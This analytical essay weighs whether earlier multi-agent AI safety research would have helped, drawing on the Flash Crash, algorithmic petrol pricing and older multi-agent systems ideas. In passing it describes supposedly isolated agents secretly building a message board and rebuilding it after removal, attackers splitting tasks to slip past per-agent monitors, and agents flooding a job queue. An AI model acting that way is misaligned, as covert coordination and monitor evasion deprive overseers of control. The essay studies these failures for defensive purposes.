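Multi-agent safety received most of its money, tests and official attention in 2025 and 2026, although people had raised the subject long before. It is tempting to conclude that the delay was costly. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Researchers could have seen the risk earlier.
2. Work done then would have produced something usable.
3. Developers would have adopted it.
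4. Adoption would have changed what happened.

The argument needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

### Who saw the risk, and when

Anderson writes that "None of this was unanticipated," referring to the espionage campaign, the British tests and the Hugging Face break-in. He cites Hammond and colleagues' classification and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned of rogue swarms and of attackers who split a harmful task among agents. Both appeared in 2025, at most about a year and a half before these events. Anderson also works for the foundation that published the classification.

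Older warnings were more general. Mogul wrote in 2006 about faulty systems made of sound components, and participants in the 2015 Berkeley workshop asked which risks were distinctive to a world of many AIs. Neither described language-model agents finding one another on a hidden message board. But in finance, interacting programs did visible damage in 2010, five years before the Future of Life Institute funded Wellman's work on trading agents.

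### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' account at length in *The Flash Crash*, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds details of the worst minutes. Times are in New York time.

1. **2:32 p.m.** On an already nervous day, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
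2. **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency trading programs, which had bought many of the contracts, start to sell as well. The price falls by about 3 percent.
3. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These fast programs pass contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their holdings.
4. **2:45:28.** Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stops trading for five seconds, after which the price steadies and begins to recover.
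5. **Until 3:00.** Many individual shares are still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices are back to normal.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). The selling program deepened the fall because it sold more when volume was high, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more. If ten programs passed one contract along within a minute, volume rose by ten and the seller's target rose by 0.9 of a contract, even though no lasting buyer had appeared.

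Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast programs traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together, they and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. A regulator looking for a fast program that malfunctioned that afternoon would probably have missed the problem.

### What the safeguards achieved

US markets already had circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, first approved them in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) explains that they did not operate in 2010 because the market fell 9 percent and the first halt required 10. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, since that trigger applied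 only before 2:30 p.m.

According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the commission approved five-minute trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010, a month after the crash. Erroneous trades could trigger these pauses, so in 2012 it approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. Trading pauses if the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds. The commission also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide trading halt to a 7 percent fall.

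These safeguards have a mixed record. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of securities and trade like shares, hit a trading pause on a single morning. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the safeguards contributed by keeping nearly half of the securities in the funds from opening on the New York Stock Exchange. With those securities not trading, the funds' own prices fell rapidly and set off further pauses, 1,278 in all.

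The market-wide halts had their first test under the new rules in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days. The SEC concluded that they had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market, but found the evidence that they calmed it "not conclusive". The stock exchanges' trade group was more positive, though it is hardly neutral because exchanges operate these halts. According to Investment Executive, the group found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

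Each of these measures came after a crash. On a London School of Economics blog, Kirilenko and colleagues pointed to another sudden price swing, in US government bonds in October 2014, and called for mechanisms to prevent such events. *Is the regime of algorithmic traders making the financial world more dangerous?* (2016), from the University of Michigan Center on Finance, Law and Policy, summarizes an article in which Wellman considered one possible mechanism, changing how markets time the matching of buy and sell orders. This would alter the conditions in which trading programs interact, while a circuit breaker only interrupts trading.

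### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Unlike the crash, which was over in minutes, pricing software can cost customers money for years. Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, so researchers and rivals' software can follow every change. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how they and two colleagues used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

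They could not see which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

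Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because local business was improving. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of support from head office, which depends less on conditions at any one station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all had adopted than where none had.

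In the published study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report no increase for stations without a competitor, and none in these small markets unless every station adopted the software. A station without a competitor could also use the software to predict demand, so better prediction alone does not explain the pattern. Hammond and colleagues repeat the lower figures from an earlier working paper by Assad, which were 9 percent overall and 28 percent where both of two stations adopted.

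The software also made stations more likely to immediately match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts quickly can keep prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two stations each earn €500 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €900 a day until the other reacts, and then both earn €300 a day for ten days before prices recover. If the reaction takes a week, the station that undercuts gains 7 × €400 = €2,800 and then loses 10 × €200 = €2,000, so undercutting is profitable. If the reaction takes an hour, the station gains only about €17 and still loses €2,000.

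The evidence for collusion is indirect. The researchers inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted pricing software, and did not know whether competing stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand acted anticompetitively.

Competition lawyers published warnings about pricing algorithms in 2015, two years before the software spread, but the warnings did little for motorists. In June 2023, Clark and Ershov wrote that a company that adopted such software on its own would still break no competition law in most countries, because those laws focus on explicit communication between sellers. They suggested a census of pricing software, bans on rules that make collusion likely, and tests in simulated markets before use.

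### What earlier work could have produced

Hammond and colleagues partly blame the neglect of multi-agent risk on a shortage of advanced agents to study. Hanson had gone further in 2019, saying it was too early for a large effort on AI risk of any kind. Both are judgements about what research can achieve, but recent experiments give them some support. For example, Anthropic's older and newer models behaved very differently when three agents had incompatible orders. If one generation of a model is a poor guide to the next, the small networks that gathered apples in 2017 would have been an even poorer guide to today's models.

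FairBot also needed knowledge of the other agent's inner workings, and LOLA worked best with it. Nobody has that knowledge of a rival's language model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that known methods for cooperation have yet to reach leading systems, but that gap is a loss from the delay only if the methods would work in those systems.

Studying one agent first was also reasonable. Critch and Krueger, who wanted more work on many agents, acknowledged that the case of one person and one system is the simplest and that much of it was still unsolved. Christiano argued in 2021 that work on aligning individual systems would still achieve more than work on bargaining between them. Few people worked on AI safety in 2016, so moving any of them to multi-agent problems would have taken effort away from single-agent problems that also arise in any group of agents. Deception is one such problem,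 since good rules of interaction offer limited protection if each agent deceives its own user.

This defence is weaker where solutions for one agent fail in a group, and Anderson cites two such results. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not. Makins and colleagues showed that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents. The defence could justify studying single agents first and assigning most researchers to them, but it does not explain why hardly any worked on groups. Christiano's view remains an opinion because nobody can rerun those years with a different division of labour.

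Early work could still have been useful for its test designs, which last longer than results. Researchers still use shared reserves to test newer models, as Piatti and colleagues did in 2024. Early work could also have brought more people into the field, and they would have stayed useful even longer than the test designs. Several researchers from the 2015 grants and the 2017 experiments went on to help write the 2025 classification, and more projects in 2015 would probably have produced more such people. Trout and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that the field has at most fifty full-time specialists, which suggests that it could use more.

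The remedies from finance and pricing would carry over only in part. A circuit breaker works regardless of how traders think, which is why a safeguard from 1988 could still halt trading programs in 2020. But it requires an operator who handles every trade, a clear measure of trouble such as a falling price, and a pause that does little harm. A company that runs thousands of agents on its own computers can meet these conditions fairly well, but nobody can stop every agent on the open internet at once. The pause in 2010 helped because the shares were still worth buying, whereas agents that are breaking into another company may continue when a pause ends.

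Simulated tests are easier to apply to language models. A regulator could cut a rival's price in an artificial market and see whether the program punishes the cut. Anthropic's pricing experiment was close to such a test. Clark and Ershov also hoped that authorities could inspect the pricing rules in a program's code. That will not work for a language model, because its code contains no written pricing rules.

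### Whether developers would have adopted it

Google DeepMind's record is evidence against the third premise. The company kept focusing on individual models for years after its own researchers helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, so having that expertise in-house did not change its priorities. System cards still contained almost no multi-agent tests 18 months after the 2025 classification, and OpenAI already had a monitor but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Developers might therefore have ignored new tools as well.

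Anthropic is a counterexample, because it changed how it trained Opus 4.8 after Claude's misconduct in Vending Bench Arena. One case cannot show how often developers would respond this way, but it makes the third premise more believable for tests that are cheap to run and reveal a problem the developer can fix.

In finance, the adoption of safeguards depended less on goodwill. Exchanges and the brokers' regulator proposed the trading pauses of June 2010, and the SEC approved them for the whole market, so no exchange lost business by adopting them alone. Petrol stations had no such rule, and the pricing software raised their profits. An AI developer in 2016 or 2020 would have been closer to the petrol stations' position, since no authority required multi-agent tests and a rival could save money by skipping them.

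### Whether it would have changed the incidents

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for the fourth premise. The monitor that OpenAI did not run came from work on single agents, and by the company's estimate it would have given warning in time. However, Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing it, and that the agents later set it up again. If staff had expected isolated agents to look for one another, they might have checked for a message board and found it, but nobody can say whether earlier research would have led them to expect this.

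The espionage campaign, in which the attackers divided up their work to avoid detection, is a better candidate. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each part of a divided attack is twice as common among attackers as among other users. If a monitor sees only one part, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 5,000, too low to act on. If it sees ten parts together, and each is independent evidence, the odds double ten times and the chance rises to about 9 percent, enough to justify a closer look.

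Anderson says that all the monitoring methods he knows of still follow agents one at a time. Earlier research might have produced a way to monitor them together. It might also have failed, since attackers can spread the parts of an attack over many accounts, and a monitor that combines weak signals will also flag many innocent users.

### Costs shown, plausible and asserted

The delay's documented effects are shortages: in 2026, companies were running large groups of agents with few tests of how those groups behave, few specialists, and older methods that nobody had adapted to leading models. An earlier start would almost certainly have produced more tests and specialists. The losses of German motorists are better measured than these shortages, but responsibility for those losses lies mainly with competition law, and a different AI safety agenda would probably not have prevented them.

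The delay plausibly made the espionage campaign harder to detect and OpenAI slower to notice that its agents were communicating. It may also have left insurers unprepared. Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from existing policies whose prices don't account for it, and they ask risk modellers to build catastrophe models that include multi-agent failures. Rapid change in AI would have made such models hard to build even without the delay.

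The claim that earlier multi-agent research would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in is only an assertion, and OpenAI's estimate suggests that a single-agent safeguard could have prevented it. The larger claim, that the delay has made a global catastrophe more likely, is also only an assertion. It might be correct, but it needs all four premises to hold for an event that has not happened, and the evidence for the third is poor even for past events.

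## Which ideas from multi-agent systems research were lost, and which returned

Some established multi-agent researchers complain about waste rather than delay. They think that developers of language-model agents are struggling with problems their field had already worked on, because the developers do not know its literature. Whether useful ideas were really lost depends on what "lost" means. It could mean that:

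- hardly anyone uses or discusses the idea any more;
- people use it under another name;
- people tried it and found it unsuitable;
- people use it without crediting those who had it first.

Losing an idea does serious harm only if the idea would have worked. Missing credit is unfair to the inventor but does users little harm, and we can't tell from a missing citation whether someone borrowed an idea or thought of it independently. Multi-agent systems research also never stopped. Its main conference, AAMAS, met for the 25th time in May 2026, so if any of its ideas were lost, they were lost only to the people who build and test language-model agents.

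### Electronic institutions

Social laws offer no protection if agents can ignore them. In the early 2000s, researchers developed electronic institutions, which build the rules into the software through which agents interact. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe them as environments that structure interaction by roles, protocols and institutional rules.

In an electronic auction house, for example, each agent enters as a buyer, a seller or the auctioneer, and the software passes on only the messages that the agent's role allows at that moment. A buyer can bid while the sale is open, but the software blocks the message if the buyer bids after the close or tries to announce the winner. The same approach would work for the two firms that share a reserve of computing time. If the software that controls the reserve refuses any request above a firm's share, each firm earns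 3, however selfish its agent is.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, had already pointed out that this suits software because a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, while human law can only penalize those who break it. Dignum and Dignum see a drawback in unbreakable rules. They argue that a norm matters most when someone has a good reason to break it, such as a man speeding to get his partner to hospital to give birth. Software that blocks every violation allows no such exception unless its designer foresaw the case.

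The idea has returned under other names, such as access control. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents, an agent would register a role such as "data analyst", and the market's software would limit it to the functions and data for that role. They cite no earlier work for this part. There is some evidence that the method works on current models. In *Worse Together*, reruns of failed group orders succeeded more often when software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages.

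### Trust and reputation

An agent in an open market has to decide whom to deal with. Computational trust models let it record how others have behaved and turn the record into an expectation. In one simple version, a partner that has kept s agreements and broken f has an estimated chance of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

of keeping the next one. A stranger starts at 50 percent. A seller that delivered nine times out of ten reaches 10/12, or 83 percent, and one that delivered once in ten falls to 2/12, or 17 percent. When agents share their records, each seller acquires a reputation.

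The bad seller can get back to 50 percent by changing its name. Miller and Drexler explained in 1988 that a system for avoiding bad performers therefore fails if new names are easy to get. A system for seeking out good performers works as long as nobody can impersonate someone else, so they expected computational markets to rely on this kind of system. To get its first job, a newcomer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if caught cheating. Suppose cheating would bring the newcomer $100, and whoever judges its work detects four cheats in five. Cheating would then lose the newcomer 0.8 times its deposit on average, so any deposit above $125 makes honesty the better choice.

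Miller and Drexler also suggested reputation services, which would buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell what they learned. Since any customer might be a reputation service, sellers would have a reason to treat all customers well.

Dignum and Dignum rate trust and reputation as absent from today's agent systems, most of which keep no record of past interactions. But safety researchers have not forgotten the subject, since Tomašev and colleagues include reputation in their proposed market and cite 2002 and 2013 reviews of the older research.

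### Languages with defined meanings

Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. If the host's agent does not know, it might ask the visitor and mention who wanted the information. Dignum and Dignum use this case to show that ordinary language can leave unclear whether a request means "tell me if you can look it up" or "find out for me." Older agent systems used a different type of message for each.

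Such languages grew out of a project that ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched around 1990. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) reports that the project's participants concluded that agents need a common notation for facts, common definitions of terms, and a common language for exchanging messages. The message language was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), began issuing its own standards in 1996. Messages in these languages carry a label for their purpose, such as "ask" or "inform", separate from their content. FIPA also defined when an agent may use each label. For example, an agent may use "inform" only for statements it believes.

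Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents on different companies' systems work together. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, told the AAMAS conference that both were rapidly gaining popularity. They standardize connections, as the older project tried to do, but mostly don't revive its attempt to give messages exact meanings. Agents still communicate mostly in ordinary language, which the receiving model has to interpret.

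The large advantage of ordinary language is that two agents can discuss something neither designer put in a vocabulary, but it takes more computation to produce than structured messages and is easier to misread. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, favour a compromise in which agents use ordinary language to make contact and sort out errors, and structured messages for anything routine. Four of them had helped design Agora, a protocol of this kind, so they have a stake in the recommendation.

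### Public commitments

FIPA's rule for "inform" refers to what the sender believes, which other agents cannot see. A public commitment avoids this problem because it is a visible record of what one agent owes another. Yoav Shoham proposed agent-oriented programming in 1991. Languages in that tradition describe an agent's commitments as well as its beliefs.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, have revived the idea for language-model agents. They write a commitment as

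C(x, y, r, u),

which means that agent x commits to agent y that if r happens, u will follow. Suppose x is a testing agent, y is a coding agent, r is "y submits a change to the program" and u is "test results are available". Once the coding agent submits a change, the testing agent owes it results. If the results do not arrive, the testing agent has violated the commitment, and the violation automatically creates a new one, which may pass the job to a human reviewer. Anyone with access to the record can see who failed, without knowing what either agent was thinking.

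People can make such commitments too. When a team leader writes "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a language model translates the sentence into the formula. If the translation is wrong, the team has a precise record of a promise the leader didn't make. Recording a commitment also doesn't enforce it. If the two firms' agents commit to restraint and firm A's agent takes from the reserve anyway, firm B still earns 0 unless somebody makes firm A compensate it.

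Dam and colleagues had built the core of their single agent by late 2025, but they had not yet implemented the system of commitments or tested it with software developers. The idea has therefore returned only as a design so far, though with full credit to the earlier research.

### Markets inside computers

The agoric papers of 1988, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, contained the most ambitious of these ideas, that programs should buy and sell computing resources among themselves. Mark Miller of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote them with Eric Drexler of MIT, who described general intelligence as a set of services three decades later.

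*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes a scheme in which the owner of a machine charges programs for processor time and storage. Auctions allocate processor time, and negotiation allocates storage. Each program passes its costs on to whoever uses it and may add a fee for its author. A program that needs another program kept in memory pays it a retainer, which covers that program's rent. The system removes programs that cannot pay their rent because nobody wants them.

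Prices let each program make decisions that would otherwise need a central planner. Suppose a program gets five requests an hour for a result that costs 2 credits to compute. Storing the result saves 10 credits an hour, so the program should store it if storage rents for 8 credits an hour and delete it if demand from other programs raises the rent to 12. It can decide this without any information about those programs.

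Miller and Drexler argued that nobody had built such a system because programmers had not yet urgently needed one, and because in small systems the burden of bookkeeping outweighs its benefits. Others took up the subject. The bibliography *Robot Markets* lists a 1992 article on Spawn, "a distributed computational economy", and *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposed markets for programs that move between computers. Miller later became chief scientist of the company Agoric. In an interview Agoric published, he discussed the 1988 papers and smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

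As part of their scheme, Miller and Drexler wanted authors to be able to keep software on secured machines and charge for each use instead of selling copies. Companies now sell access to their leading language models this way. But agents seldom have to pay for scarce resources. A price might have discouraged the flooding of Anthropic's job queue. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the roughly 20,500 requests behind each accepted job would have cost about $2, while an agent that asked once and waited would have paid almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage such flooding. A tax works only on agents that have a budget and try to preserve it, and it may also discourage useful messages.

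### Social laws and the contract net

Social laws became part of a broader study of norms, which covers obligations and permissions as well as prohibitions. The agent described by Dam and colleagues is supposed to check first its goals, then its plans, and finally its actions against such norms. The closest thing in common use is the guardrails that developers add to language models, and these can be inconsistent. Dignum and Dignum report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people but told one about tall people.

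The contract net's division of labour is now widespread, but its bidding is less common. Wooldridge gives Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for solving complex problems, as an example of a team of specialists organized exactly as researchers envisaged decades ago. According to La Malfa and colleagues, most current frameworks direct their agents through a fixed workflow or an orchestrator, a central program or model that assigns the work. A company that owns every agent can assign the tasks itself. Bidding is more useful when agents know their own costs better than any central planner does. In Dignum and Dignum's example, each truck in a fleet works out what a new parcel would add to its planned route, and the truck with the lowest bid gets the parcel.

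| Idea | Original purpose | Standing in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic institutions | Make agents keep to the rules | Renamed, as roles and access controls | Agents may find ways around the controlled channels |
| Computational reputation | Help agents choose partners | Proposed again with credit, rarely used | Owners can rename, copy or alter agents |
| KQML and FIPA languages | Give messages exact meanings | New protocols standardize connections, but most content is ordinary language | Fixed vocabularies are narrow, and nobody can check a model's beliefs |
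| Public commitments | Record what agents owe one another | Revived with credit, not yet tested | Somebody must translate and enforce them |
| Computational markets | Allocate processor time and storage | Charging per use is common, but markets between agents are mostly proposals | Bookkeeping costs, and agents that do not care about money |
| Social laws | Prevent conflicts in advance | Continued as norms and guardrails | Designers cannot list every action |
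| Contract net | Match tasks with machines | Division of labour is common, bidding is rare | Central assignment is simpler for a single owner |

### What the complaint shows

Botti argues mainly from terminology. His best example is a smart home that IBM presented as "agentic AI", in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers have for decades called this a multi-agent system. The example shows that companies rename old ideas, but it doesn't show that IBM's engineers missed a method that would have helped them. Botti also concedes that language models made agents far more flexible, and that the older field's development tools appeared very slowly.

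Dignum and Dignum go further and compare ten older concepts with current practice. They rate negotiation and reputation as absent, institutions as not modelled and communication as ad hoc. They do not explain which systems they examined or how they reached the ratings. At least one rating is doubtful, because they describe voting as not used, while La Malfa and colleagues complain that several systems amount to little more than a majority vote. Dignum and Dignum put part of the blame on their own community, which they say "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

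La Malfa and colleagues looked at about 110 papers that test groups of language-model agents and found that the vast majority represented the agents' surroundings as text. They found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting at their own pace instead of in turns or in parallel batches. For comparison, they mention a public list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents, though they do not report checking every paper on it. Of more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour, only a few defined a way to measure it.

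These counts are good evidence that the older methods were neglected, but the neglect did harm only if those methods would have helped. The closest evidence is a survey, cited by La Malfa and colleagues, that traced 37 percent of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents. The survey does not show that KQML or a trust model would have prevented those failures. A fair test would run the same team on the same tasks with and without the older method, as *Worse Together* did with its block on orders.

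La Malfa and colleagues also report the case against their position. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all favour simple designs, and an orchestrator may be enough for a team with one owner. The need for coordination tools could also shrink. Kim, Gu and colleagues kept instructions, tools and computing budgets constant while varying how agents coordinated, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. This counts against elaborate teams, but it does not address cases where agents have different owners and have to deal with one another anyway.

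### The problem of opaque agents

A more basic reply is that the older tools were made for agents whose reasoning people could read. In the field's best-known design, a program stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. An engineer can use this data to find which goal led to an action, but can't look up a language model's intentions in the same way.

Dignum and Dignum partly concede the point, writing that some of their concepts are hard to apply as long as agents are black boxes that people cannot reason about. They suggest starting with a conventional agent and using language models only for particular parts, so that the conventional agent can check the results. If it has no suitable plan, it asks the user. They prefer this to an agent that always acts, because other agents may act on a mistake long before anyone notices. But the agent would lose much of the flexibility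 that made language models attractive.

Dam and colleagues' design follows the same pattern. Their coding agent has readable goals and plans, and one plan includes asking a language model whether a task is feasible before starting it. An engineer can see that the agent asked and what the model answered, but not why the model gave that answer.

Opacity is a serious objection to FIPA's definitions, which depend on what the sender believes. It is a much weaker objection to institutions, reputation, deposits or public commitments, because these depend on what agents do. Even in the 1990s, a company could not read the code of a rival's agent, so tools for agents with different owners had to work without seeing inside them.

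Those tools have another weakness with language models. An electronic institution controls only the channels its designers know about. At OpenAI, supposedly isolated agents turned an internal system into an unplanned message board, which rules for an official channel would not have covered. An agent that writes and runs its own code can also find actions that no designer listed.

### Two returns

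Tomašev and colleagues respond to the problem of opacity by seeking to regulate the visible interactions between agents, which they consider easier than aligning a hidden thought process. In the market they propose, each agent has an unforgeable identity tied to a legally responsible owner. A ledger records what agents do, and each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits money, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

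Miller and Drexler proposed a very similar deposit 37 years earlier. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's 2019 report but not the agoric papers, though the omission probably mattered little because they reached the same mechanism anyway. The older paper does raise a useful question about identity. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory of agents and their owners, but they also worry that powerful people or agents might capture the market's central infrastructure. Miller and Drexler's system for finding good performers needs no such directory, as long as nobody can impersonate anyone else. Without a directory, though, a victim would have more trouble finding somebody to sue.

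Language models also offer a way to judge the quality of work, which the older designs lacked. An ordinary smart contract can check whether an agent stayed within its computing limit, but not whether a long report is any good. Tomašev and colleagues would have an AI judge decide that. This makes the market useful for much more varied work, but it also makes decisions harder to inspect again, because the judge is a model, and other agents may try to manipulate it. They acknowledge this risk and add that many of their proposed measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

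Anthropic began studying reputation because of its experiments. In August 2026, it concluded that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and called for new solutions. It compared agents with human institutions such as courts and peer review, but did not mention the software versions that multi-agent researchers had built. That omission supports the complaint, and so does one of Anthropic's own tests. In the experiment with four scouts, it compared the AI models with a basic trust model, a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Even the newer AI models had closed only part of the gap between believing everyone and detecting the liar perfectly.

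Anthropic also pointed out that people can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at any time, a problem that returning to the older models would not solve. By the simple formula above, an agent that has done 99 jobs without a failure has a 99 percent chance of doing the next one well. If its owner copies it and gives the copy different instructions, the copy may inherit a record that no longer describes it. Agents that run on the same model may also share a flaw, so one agent's failure should reduce trust in all of them, but separate records would not reflect this. A reputation attached to the owner would survive copying and updates, and the owner has future income to lose, but customers would learn less from it about the particular agent doing the work.
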